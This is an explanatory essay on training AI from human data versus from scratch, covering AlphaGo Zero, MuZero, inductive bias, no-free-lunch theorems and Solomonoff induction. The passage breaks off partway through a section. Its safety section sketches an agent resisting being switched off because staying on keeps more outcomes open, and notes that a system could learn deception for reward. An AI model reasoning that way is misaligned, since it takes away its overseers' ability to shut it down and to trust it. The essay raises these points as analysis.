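# Should AI learn from human data or from scratch? Inherited bias and human values

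## What does it mean to train an AI with or without human data?

Most AI systems in wide use today learned first from material that people produced. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It learns to predict human writing. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* lists books, websites and forums as the usual sources of that writing. Human data includes such text, as well as images, recorded behaviour and people's judgments of what a program has done.

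A program can also learn from scratch, which means it starts with random weights, acts in some environment, and does more of whatever earns a good score. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go from the London laboratory DeepMind. Unlike earlier versions of AlphaGo, which had learned from thousands of human games, AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, as Silver and Hassabis recount in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017). It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

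Human writing contains prejudice and error as well as knowledge, so a system that never learns from it might avoid that prejudice and error. It might also miss what human writing shows about what people care about and how they expect others to treat them. Whether either is true depends a good deal on what "without human data" means in practice.

### How a network learns

The first and largest stage in building a language model is pretraining. The network receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next fragment of a word). The training program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the word the human writer used more probable. The penalty for each prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave that word. The penalty is about 0.7 if the network gave the word one chance in two, and about 4.6 if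 it gave it one chance in a hundred. Over many such adjustments, the network learns whatever makes human text predictable, including grammar and chemistry but also common misconceptions and stock remarks about foreigners. The formula doesn't measure whether a sentence is true or fair. The result is a base model, which developers usually train further to act as an assistant or agent.

Imitation of recorded behaviour works in the same way, with actions in place of words. For the original AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, took 30 million positions from a server where people play Go online and trained a network to predict the human player's next move. On positions outside the training set it picked the human move 57.0% of the time. If $s$ is the position, $a$ the move that the human made and $\sigma$ the weights,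 each training step changes the weights by

$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

which simply means: in the direction that makes the human's move more probable. It does so whether the move was good or bad.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. It needs a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and AlphaGo's was about as simple as such a rule can be: nothing during the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second stage of AlphaGo's training used this update:

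$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a \mid s)}{\partial \rho}\, z$$

The two formulas look almost identical, but this one uses no human examples. Here $a$ is a move that the program itself made, $\rho$ is its current set of weights, and $z$ is the final result of the game for the player who made the move. Training makes moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less probable.

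In this second stage, AlphaGo's network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, because constant practice against the current version might have fitted it too closely to one opponent. Reinforcement learning in which a system practises against copies of itself is called self-play. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the network it had started from, which had learned only by imitation.

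That starting point is a prior, meaning whatever makes a learner favour some conclusions before it has seen the evidence. AlphaGo kept a human prior even during play. It chose moves by searching through possible continuations, and the imitative network determined which ones it tried first. The imitative network did this better than the stronger network produced by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning settles on the single best one. So human data can help a system even when its goal is not to resemble people.

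*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. The program began with random weights and searched 1,600 simulated continuations before each move. Even a poor network, combined with search, usually finds stronger moves than it would alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network guides the next round of search, which produces better moves to train on. In its first run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days.

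### How much human input remains

AlphaGo Zero used no human data, but its designers still built a good deal into it, as the paper by Silver and colleagues openly describes. They gave the program the complete rules, including the legal moves in each position, and a scoring method chosen because ordinary human scoring is ill-defined for unfinished games. They shaped the input like the 19 × 19 board, and the training used the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected. The network's general design came from image recognition. The program still counts as learning from scratch because none of this is a record of how people play.

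DeepMind then removed some of the rules as well. AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), still used the rules in its search to work out the position after a move, list the moves available there, and recognise the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three uses with a model that the program, MuZero, learned from its own games. The paper's description of this as mastery without any knowledge of the rules is accurate for the planner, but the program still received the legal moves at the actual position on the board, and a working implementation of the game returned each new position and the final result.

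None of these programs is as general as a language model. AlphaZero's method worked for three games, but each game needed its own network. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

Many newer systems mix the approaches. AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for formal mathematics, combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. Silver and Sutton write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that it began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaProof's reward came from software. For chatbots, the reward has often come from people who compare or rate the model's answers, so human data enters through both the training text and the reward.

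David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of that field, prefer what they call grounded rewards, which are signals that the environment supplies, such as an exam result or a resting heart rate. A person's report that a cake tasted good also counts as grounded because it measures a consequence of the recipe, whereas an expert's opinion of the recipe before anyone has baked it does not count. Silver and Sutton concede in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience.

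A general learner trained without human data remains a plan. Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by his investors Huang and Lin, describes the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." This is stricter than Silver's essay with Sutton, which allows that a small amount of human data may guide a large amount of autonomous learning. Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) reports that the company had raised $1.1 billion by April 2026 without an established commercial product. In September, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) still described the system as something the company wants to build.

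| System | Human data in training | Other human input |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained language model | Very large amounts of human text | Network design, selection of texts |
| AlphaGo | 30 million positions from human games, followed by self-play | Rules, hand-built features, reward for winning |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | Rules, scoring, board-shaped input, board symmetries, reward for winning |
| MuZero | None | No rules in the planner; legal moves at the current position, results from the game |
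| Pretrained model with further reinforcement learning | Human text, sometimes also human ratings | Choice of tasks, reward function or automatic checker |
| General learner without pretraining (planned) | None, according to its backers | Training environments and rewards |

### What "bias" means

People who argue over whether AI should learn from human data often use the word "bias" for different things. In machine learning it has a neutral technical sense, called inductive bias. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who used the word for anything, apart from agreement with the training examples, that leads a learner to choose one generalisation over another. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the example of a program that can only fit straight lines, $y = Ax + B$. If the truth is $y = x^2$, no amount of data will make its predictions accurate.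 Inductive bias is not a fault in itself, though, because a learner with no built-in preferences could not go beyond the cases it had already seen.

A systematic error of judgment is a mistake that people make again and again in the same direction, such as expecting a project to finish sooner than it does. Social prejudice is a lower opinion, or worse treatment, of people because of the group they belong to. When a model takes over either of these from human data, it has an inherited bias. Silver and Sutton are mainly worried about errors in reasoning. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, they write, might have explained a physical problem in terms of animism, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. (Newton's mechanics is an excellent approximation and hardly a fallacy, so the example covers the limits of what people knew as well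 as their mistakes.)

A hypothetical case shows how independent these faults are. Suppose a building firm trains a model to forecast how long its jobs will take, using its managers' past estimates as data. One job takes 15 weeks whoever leads the team. The managers guess 10 weeks if a man leads it and 12 if a woman does, so they are too optimistic about everyone and also prejudiced against women. The model can only fit a straight line relating a job's length to its size, although large jobs take disproportionately long.

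Allowing the model to fit a curve removes that restriction, so it reproduces the managers' estimates of 10 weeks for men's teams and 12 for women's more closely. Suppose the firm instead adds four weeks to every estimate, which is the average shortfall if men and women lead equally many teams. The forecasts, now 14 and 16 weeks, are right on average, but the gap between men and women is still two weeks. If the firm gives women's teams the same 10-week estimate as men's, the gap closes, but every forecast is five weeks short.

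The firm could also discard the estimates and train on recorded completion dates, which is the closest thing here to learning from experience. This would remove both human faults from the data, though a model limited to straight lines would still go wrong on large jobs. But removing both faults depends on the firm having treated its teams alike. If it had given women's teams fewer workers, their jobs really would have taken longer, and the dates would reflect that prejudice even without the managers' estimates.

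### Knowing values and being guided by them

A similar distinction applies to "human values", meaning what people care about and the norms they hold each other to. Here, a system knows these values if it can predict what people would want, approve of or resent. It is guided by them if they shape what it does. A swindler may understand a victim's hopes and loyalties well and use that understanding against them.

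AlphaGo predicted human moves and pursued its goal in separate parts of the program. One of its networks predicted the moves, and the search used those predictions to try to win. DeepMind could have changed either part without changing the other. In a language model the separation is much harder to see, because the same weights can continue a letter from a kind nurse or from a fraudster. Being able to continue both does not determine which writer the model will resemble when it acts.

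The reverse is also possible. Silver and Sutton imagine a user who asks an assistant to improve their fitness, and a reward that combines heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Training on that reward could produce a system that serves the user's wish fairly well without knowing why anyone wants to be healthy. How well it does so depends on how closely those three measurements reflect fitness.

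### Two claims

The supposed tradeoff consists of two claims:

1. Learning from scratch avoids inherited bias.
2. Learning from scratch loses human values.

Read literally, the first claim, that a system trained without human data has no inherited bias, is true by definition, because inherited bias comes from human data. The claim worth testing is that such a system also lacks the faults themselves. People still write its reward function and build its environment, and it may independently develop errors that resemble human ones. A fair test would compare two systems of the same design, one trained with human data and one without, and look for the same faults in both.

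The second claim could be about knowledge of human values or about being guided by them. A system trained from scratch might never form the concepts in which people express their values, or it might form them and have no reason to act on them. The word "loses" implies that training on human data supplies both the knowledge and the guidance, which also needs evidence.

Training an AI without human data involves a tradeoff only if it both avoids human bias and loses human values. Either could be true without the other. Results from Go alone cannot settle whether both are true. They can show whether self-play escapes the habits of human players, but the only value at stake in the game is winning, which AlphaGo Zero's designers wrote into the reward function themselves.

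## Why do some researchers want to leave human data out?

The researchers who want to do without human data mostly come from reinforcement learning. They think a system that learns from people will eventually get stuck at what people already know, and this worries them more than prejudice does. Some of their supporters add that a system trained without human examples might be safer.

### The Bitter Lesson

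*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first and satisfied them, but progress then levelled off. The breakthrough came from a rival method that used more computation and less human insight. Sutton attributes this to computing power getting steadily cheaper. A chess rule an expert writes by hand will be about as useful in ten years as it is now, but a program that improves by searching through more moves gets better with every generation of chips.

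Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. He concludes that developers should build in only general methods of search and learning, because they want agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

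Sutton objects to knowledge that programmers write in by hand, not to human data as such. He credits modern speech recognition partly to "huge training sets", which consist of recordings of people talking. Language models could support either side. They apply a general learning method with enormous amounts of computation, as he recommends, but much of what they learn is what people have already discovered. The essay becomes an argument against human data only if one also assumes that human writing, like the expert's chess rule, is a stock of knowledge that doesn't grow when computers get faster. The main evidence for that assumption comes from Go.

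### What AlphaGo Zero was compared with

People usually cite AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who said the win suggested that systems based on reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". AlphaGo Zero had overtaken AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, while AlphaGo Lee had trained for months.

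But besides learning without human games, AlphaGo Zero had a better network design than the program it beat. To measure the effect of design, Silver and colleagues trained four different networks on the same games. A newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, a rating system in which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Merging the network that chose moves with the one that evaluated positions added roughly another 600. Much of the 100–0 margin may therefore have come from the better network design.

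In a second comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It picked the human move 60.4% of the time on games outside its training set, which beat the previous best results. The player that used this network was stronger at first, and its network remained better than AlphaGo Zero's at predicting what professionals would play and which of them would win. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours, which showed that predicting experts and playing well are different skills. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy different in kind from human play.

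This experiment compares pure imitation with pure self-play, so it can't show whether starting from human games harms a system that then trains by self-play. The match against AlphaGo Master is a closer test, because Master used AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm and network design but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master also kept some hand-built features and a fast method of playing out games to the end, so the human games were not the only difference between the two systems.

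| Opponent | How the opponent learned | Result for AlphaGo Zero | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | Human games only | Ahead within 24 hours | The opponent had no self-play |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | 100–0 after 3 days | Network design, hand-built features, search |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | 89–11 after 40 days | Hand-built features, fast playouts |

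The match with Master suggests that starting from human data may put a system at a lasting disadvantage. But Master had beaten the best professionals 60–0 in online games, so if human games limited its strength, the limit was well above the level of any human player.

AlphaGo Zero's choice of corner sequences shows a benefit of self-play. After 47 hours of training, it most often played a sequence that professionals also use, but it later came to prefer a variation they had not known. Training a program only to match professional games would not have rewarded that change.

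### The ceiling argument

Silver and Sutton apply the lesson of Go to AI in general. They argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably can't go far beyond them in important fields. A simplified case shows why. Suppose that in some position nine Go experts out of ten play move A, and one in ten plays B, which is actually better. If a network gives A the probability $p$ and B the rest, its average penalty for predicting the experts is

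$$-0.9\log p - 0.1\log(1-p)$$

This is smallest when $p = 0.9$. Training on more games from the same kinds of expert will bring the network closer to playing B one time in ten, no matter how much better B is.

Suppose that experts rate the network's moves, each approving of the move they would have played. A gets approval nine times in ten, so reinforcement learning makes A more frequent until B disappears. In this example, training on human approval is worse than imitation, which would at least keep B as frequent as it is in human play. Silver and Sutton say that relying on such judgments usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling", since the agent can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. If the reward were the result of the game, training would favour B, provided that the network tried B often enough to learn that it was better.

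A model trained on human data may still do better than the average person, though. If experts at a game make different mistakes, the move most of them choose may be better than any one expert's typical move. A model that has read both chemistry and medicine may connect facts that no single reader has put together. The argument for leaving human data out is strongest when most of the sources share the same mistakes.

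Silver and Sutton also expect the supply of high-quality human data to run out. They say that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing", though they offer no measurements. And they doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, because a system that learned to think from experience might find more efficient ways of reasoning that look nothing like sentences.

All of this supports letting a system go beyond human data, but it gives less reason to exclude that data from the start. AlphaProof, their own example of a program that explored mathematics beyond existing proofs, began with human proofs.

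### A language model in a flat-Earth society

Silver has since taken a harder line. In an April 2026 WIRED interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel that has provided "an amazing shortcut", and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. He also imagines taking a large language model back to a time when everyone believed that the Earth was flat. Silver says that unless the model could interact with the world, it would go on believing this, even if it kept improving its own code. A system that could learn about the world for itself might discover the truth.

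This is a good illustration of an error that all the sources share. When every author says that the Earth is flat, predicting those authors well means saying so too, and a model that rewrites its code to predict them better will only say so more reliably. (Some researchers have trained models only on old texts, which is about as near to a real test as anyone can get.)

But people who believe in a flat Earth may still write down observations that contradict it. Their sailors might record that a departing ship's hull disappears before its mast, and their astronomers that the Earth's shadow on the Moon is always round. A model that could reason well about those records might find the mistake without making new observations. The thought experiment also works only because Silver cuts the model off from the world. If the same model could send out ships and read the results, it would have the contact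 with reality that he says it lacks, and it would still have learned from human text. So his example is a strong argument for giving AI systems that contact, but it doesn't show that they should begin with random weights.

A learner that starts from scratch also needs the right evidence. An agent that never left one small town would have little reason to think that the Earth was round. And if it learned inside a simulation that the flat-Earth society had programmed, it would conclude by trial and error that the Earth was flat. This matters because Silver plans to use simulations.

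### The companies acting on the idea

WIRED reports that investors valued Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, at $5.1 billion when it raised its $1.1 billion. According to Kahn, this was the largest seed investment (a start-up's first major round of funding) ever made in Europe. The company has since taken on six senior researchers and managers as "cofounders". Three of them worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google Cloud will supply the computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

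The company has so far announced only funding, staff and computing power. Silver told WIRED that he wants to put agents in simulations where they will learn to achieve goals and collaborate with one another, but he was guarded about what the simulations would contain.

Sutton founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reported the launch in July. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, the lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion adjustable weights that could learn and plan in real time on 20 watts of power, roughly what a human brain uses. The agent would keep learning while in use, whereas today's developers usually train a model first and then leave its weights unchanged.

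One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton considers it "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

Sutton complains that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own outputs, and so can't make real discoveries. This may be true of a language model working alone, but developers can supply the evaluation separately, as they did in AlphaProof with a proof checker.

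Although Sutton and Silver wrote their essay together, their companies are pursuing different replacements for human data. Sequoia Capital reports that Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its picture of the world. If they are right, an agent trained in Silver's simulations would still have much to learn in the real world. But learning from real-world experience has problems too, and almost none of them arise in Go, where AlphaGo Zero got its results.

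### From Go to the world

AlphaGo Zero had a perfect simulator, because the rules of Go determine exactly what the board looks like after each move. The program could try out a line of play and then take it back. It could also gather experience extremely fast, playing the 4.9 million games of its first run at roughly 19 a second. If each game had been a real experiment lasting one day, running them one after another would have taken more than 13,000 years. Running experiments side by side would help, but testing whether a medicine is still safe after ten years of use would still take ten years. Human records are valuable for such questions because people have already spent the time.

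Even MuZero, whose planner worked without the rules, learned from games that could be restarted as often as needed and where bad moves did no damage. A robot learning to care for patients could not practise this way.

The score in Go is also undisputed. The reward for improving a school or running a hospital is much harder to write down, and people disagree about it even when they have all the facts. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the earlier generation of game-playing agents never got from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many "seemingly ill-defined rewards". They propose a reward that combines measurements from the environment to suit each user's goal.

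Self-play had another advantage: it always supplied an opponent of about the right strength. When AlphaGo Zero was a beginner, so was its opponent, and the two improved together. An agent trained to reduce carbon emissions has no such opponent. If its early attempts all fail, the reward gives it almost nothing to learn from, and human examples are one of the most practical ways to get it past that stage.

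Some fields do resemble Go. A proof checker can accept or reject a formal proof without anyone's opinion, and a computer can run a program to see whether it works. Results from self-play are therefore better evidence about mathematics and programming than about medicine or government. But Silver told WIRED that superintelligence should discover new forms of science, technology, government and economics for itself. Results from Go are the weakest evidence about government and economics, because people would first have to agree on what counts as winning.

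### Would it be safer?

Ravi Mhatre, whose firm Lightspeed Ventures is one of Ineffable's main investors, told WIRED that Silver's approach may also be a better way to build an AI that does what people want, because it depends less on learning from human behaviour. WIRED doesn't explain how this would work. Perhaps a system that has never read about fraud or revenge would be less likely to copy them, but it could still learn to deceive by itself if deception earned more reward.

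Silver makes the more modest claim that simulations will let researchers see how an agent treats others, including less intelligent agents, before it acts in the world. That would be useful, though good conduct in a simulation is only partial evidence of how the agent will behave elsewhere.

In their essay, Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make a system harder to interpret. They also expect some safety benefits. An agent could notice that it was causing distress and change course, and developers could correct a bad reward over time. Both benefits come from continued learning, so a system that began with human text could have them too. A third benefit is that real experiments take time, which might slow how quickly AI improves itself, though training in fast simulations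 would remove at least part of that delay.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a more general reason for optimism in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that people's urge to dominate one another evolved as their ancestors competed for survival and status, and does not come from intelligence. Machines have no such history, so in their view, however intelligent machines become, they will have no drive to take over unless someone gives them one.

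The usual reply is that an agent can seek power without any such drive, because power helps with almost any goal. Suppose an agent can either let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leaves $k$ other outcomes open. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of these outcomes, the chance that staying on is the better choice is

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

With three outcomes open, that is three times in four. The agent doesn't need to fear being switched off or enjoy being in charge. The calculation assumes that the agent plans ahead and that its goal is picked at random. Developers don't pick goals at random, and they might manage to design one that gives the agent no reason to resist. Still, the reply shows that lacking evolved drives is not enough to make a capable agent safe.

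Zador and LeCun were writing about machines in general, but their argument seems to fit a system trained from scratch better than a language model. A language model did not evolve either, but its training text was written by people, who did, and is full of their ambitions and fears. However, self-play rewards a program for beating others, so a system that learned mainly by competing could develop something like a habit of domination without any human examples.

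Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, are concerned with a narrower practice. They describe alignment as changing a model's weights $\theta$ with an eye to the distance between the model and some target $\omega$:

$$\lVert f(\theta) - g(\omega) \rVert$$

Here $f$ and $g$ put the model and the target into a form that allows comparison. Alignment is "empirical" when the target is observed human behaviour, and "prescriptive" when the target is a set of principles stated in advance. The paper opposes empirical alignment before a model goes into use, because any errors in the observations become mixed into the model's weights and are hard to separate out.

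They expect many such errors. The people who rate a chatbot's answers are not a random sample of humanity. Raters may tend to agree with whatever they read, or to pick the first or last option on a list. Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't remove these distortions. Seeing an AI's answers may also change what people prefer, so their preferences can shift while developers are trying to match them.

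People's choices can be inconsistent too. Someone might prefer a flat by the park to one near work, the one near work to one by the sea, and the one by the sea to the one by the park. Most people who do this would agree on reflection that they shouldn't. Rodemann and colleagues therefore favour a procedure that infers what it can from earlier answers instead of asking. After the first two answers, it would conclude that this person prefers the park to the sea. The result is always consistent, but for this person it depends on the order of the questions. If the procedure had asked first about work and the sea, then about the sea and the park, it would have ranked the flat near work highest.

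Their experimental example compares two ways of choosing each next word from a language model's predictions. One method produced text that was statistically closer to human writing, with a similarity score of about 87 against 83. Yet 66% of human evaluators found the other method's text more coherent. This is good evidence that resembling people and pleasing them are different goals. It is weaker evidence against learning from observed preferences, because the evaluators' preferences determined which method was judged better.

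Rodemann and colleagues also cite AlphaGo Zero, but to support a more radical position than their own, that any alignment to humans may limit what an AI can discover. They say their paper is not a call to abandon alignment, and they don't propose training models without human text. The principles they would use instead of observed behaviour also come from people. The consistency rule in the example of the flats barely restricts what an agent can want, and an agent that cared only about making paperclips could obey it perfectly. A rule against causing harm is more restrictive, but an agent needs some concept of harm before it can follow the rule.

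## Can any system learn without priors?

A learner must have priors even if it has no human data, because examples alone never settle what to expect in a case it hasn't seen. AlphaGo Zero had no human games to learn from, and its designers wrote that it learned *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, but it still had priors.

### Why examples are not enough

Tom Mitchell made this argument in 1980. Gordon and desJardins quote him as defining inductive bias as any reason for preferring one generalisation over another except "strict consistency with the instances". A learner without inductive bias can therefore use its examples only to reject the rules that contradict them. If the remaining rules disagree about a new case, it has no way to choose between them.

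Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use an example small enough to check by hand. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three facts: whether it is hot or cold, whether its colour is bright or dull, and whether it reeks. That makes $2^3 = 8$ kinds of bowl. A rule marks each kind as tasty or not, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. Suppose this person has tried the six kinds that are cold, dull or both, and disliked them all. Only four of the 256 rules fit:

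| Rule | Hot, bright, no smell | Hot, bright, reeking |
|---|---|---|
| No oatmeal is tasty | Not tasty | Not tasty |
| Hot, bright oatmeal is tasty unless it reeks | Tasty | Not tasty |
| Hot, bright oatmeal is tasty only if it reeks | Not tasty | Tasty |
| All hot, bright oatmeal is tasty | Tasty | Tasty |

For each untried kind, two rules predict a tasty bowl and two predict a bad one. Trying one would eliminate two rules, but the other two would still disagree about the last kind. An unbiased learner could taste seven of the eight kinds and still have no basis for predicting whether the eighth is tasty.

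Most people would bet on the hot, bright oatmeal that doesn't reek. This sensible guess comes from what they already know about food, not from the six bowls. A program that preferred rules mentioning the fewest facts would conclude that no oatmeal is tasty.

A stronger bias makes learning faster. Suppose a program considers only eight rules: all oatmeal is tasty, none is, or tastiness depends on just one of the three facts. Two bad bowls can then eliminate every rule except "no oatmeal is tasty", if one is cold, bright and odourless and the other is hot, dull and reeking. But if the true rule is that hot, bright oatmeal is tasty, the program can't learn it, however many bowls it tries.

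### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem extends the argument to learners that do have a bias. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, "as many" possible truths that favour the first as favour the second. He counted only errors on cases outside the training set. For problems like the oatmeal one, and any training sample that leaves out some cases, Sterkenburg and Grünwald state the theorem as

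$$\mathbb{E}_{f \sim \mathcal{U}}\left[L_{\overline{S}}(A(S))\right] = \frac{1}{2}$$

Here $f$ is the true rule, $S$ is the training sample with the correct answers, and $A(S)$ is the rule that algorithm $A$ produces from $S$. $L_{\overline{S}}$ is the share of unseen cases that $A(S)$ gets wrong. $\mathcal{U}$ means that the average treats every possible true rule as equally likely.

In the oatmeal example, a learner that predicts "not tasty" for both remaining bowls makes no errors under one of the four rules, one error under two of them, and two errors under the last. Its average error rate is $(0 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} + 1)/4 = \frac{1}{2}$. Any other pair of predictions has the same average error rate, and so does tossing a coin.

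An odd consequence of the theorem is that cross-validation and anti-cross-validation do equally well when averaged over all possible truths. Cross-validation is a standard procedure that tests several learning methods on examples held back from training and keeps the most accurate, while anti-cross-validation keeps the least accurate. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, admits that it is difficult to construct cases in which anti-cross-validation wins, and hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it.

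All of this depends on the uniform average. Treating all 256 rules as equally likely amounts to assuming that a separate coin toss decides whether each kind of oatmeal is tasty, so the first six bowls give no information about the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the theorem then shows only that all algorithms are equal in a universe where learning is impossible.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for a related theorem about searching for the best option. All search methods perform equally well on average when every problem in a set is equally likely and shuffling a problem's scores among its options always gives another problem in the set. They think practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. Go doesn't look like a shuffled problem, since two boards that differ by one unimportant stone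 usually favour the same player.

Wolpert says he never meant to advocate the uniform distribution. He replies to such objections that we can know the world is regular without knowing which algorithm suits its regularities. An algorithm does well when its assumptions match the problems it is used on, and anyone who claims a match needs a reason for it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also defend a weaker statement that needs no averaging. Any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well, which is enough to rule out a universal learner. They add that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules that someone chooses for the problem. They argue that it therefore makes more sense to ask whether the chosen rules suit the problem than whether the algorithm is best at everything.

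These results don't require the bias to come from human data. A preference for smooth curves, or for laws that stay the same over time, would count as an inductive bias, and a program can have either without training on any human writing. An agent that could try every case, such as all eight bowls of oatmeal, wouldn't need to generalise. But Go has more possible positions than the observable universe has atoms, and AlphaGo Zero saw only a tiny fraction of them.

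### Solomonoff's ideal learner

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner that seems to avoid choosing a set of candidate rules, because it considers every rule a computer could follow. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains that he asked how likely a universal computer, one that can run any program, is to print a particular sequence when given random programs.

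 If the programs come from coin tosses, a particular program that is $\ell$ bits long turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Adding up all the programs that would produce the data gives the prior, which *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) writes as

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $x$ is the sequence of bits so far, $U$ is the computer, and the sum covers every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$. The learner finds the probability that the next bit is 1 by dividing $M(x1)$ by $M(x)$, where $x1$ is $x$ followed by a 1.

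Suppose only two programs fit the data. One is 10 bits long and predicts a 1, and the other is 13 bits long and predicts a 0. Their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-13}$, a ratio of eight to one, so the learner gives the 1 a probability of 8/9. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, which builds in a preference for simple explanations.

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, combines this method of prediction with a rule for choosing actions. In simplified form, it follows the policy $\pi$ (a plan for what to do in every situation) that maximises

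$$\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)} R_q(\pi)$$

where $q$ runs over all the programs that could be generating the agent's surroundings, given what it has observed, and $R_q(\pi)$ is the total reward that the policy would earn if $q$ were the true one. AIXI needs no human text, no example games and no rules, so it is about as close as theory comes to the agent that learns only from experience. It still needs someone to define the reward.

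No one can build AIXI or run Solomonoff's method exactly, because both are uncomputable. Both also depend on the choice of reference machine, $U$, and that choice is a prior. It resembles the choice of a programming language, because a task that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. On a different machine, the program that predicts a 1 might need 14 bits and the program that predicts a 0 only 8. The ratio would then be 64 to one in favour of a 0, although the data are the same.

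Defenders reply that the choice of universal machine matters less as data accumulate. Suppose the learner always predicts the more probable bit. Each time it is wrong, the programs that made the same prediction drop out, and they held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight started at no more than 1, and the true program, which is $\ell$ bits long, keeps its weight of $2^{-\ell}$ throughout, so the learner can make at most $\ell$ mistakes. One universal machine can imitate another by first running a translator program of fixed length, so switching to a machine that needs a 1,000-bit translator raises this limit by 1,000. A thousand extra mistakes would hardly matter in millions of games of self-play, but they would matter a great deal if each were a failed medical treatment.

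*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that even this defence fails for any learner that someone could build. Such a learner would have to use a computable approximation, and these approximations lose the guarantee that different starting points will converge on the same predictions whatever the truth is. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) also maintains that there is no universal prior. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) disagrees and proposes using a physical measure of complexity to choose the machine, but it accepts that everyday, large-scale problems would be infeasible without prior information about the subject.

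### Where people come in

Real systems get their priors from their designers. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a mind, natural or artificial, as the product of four things:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

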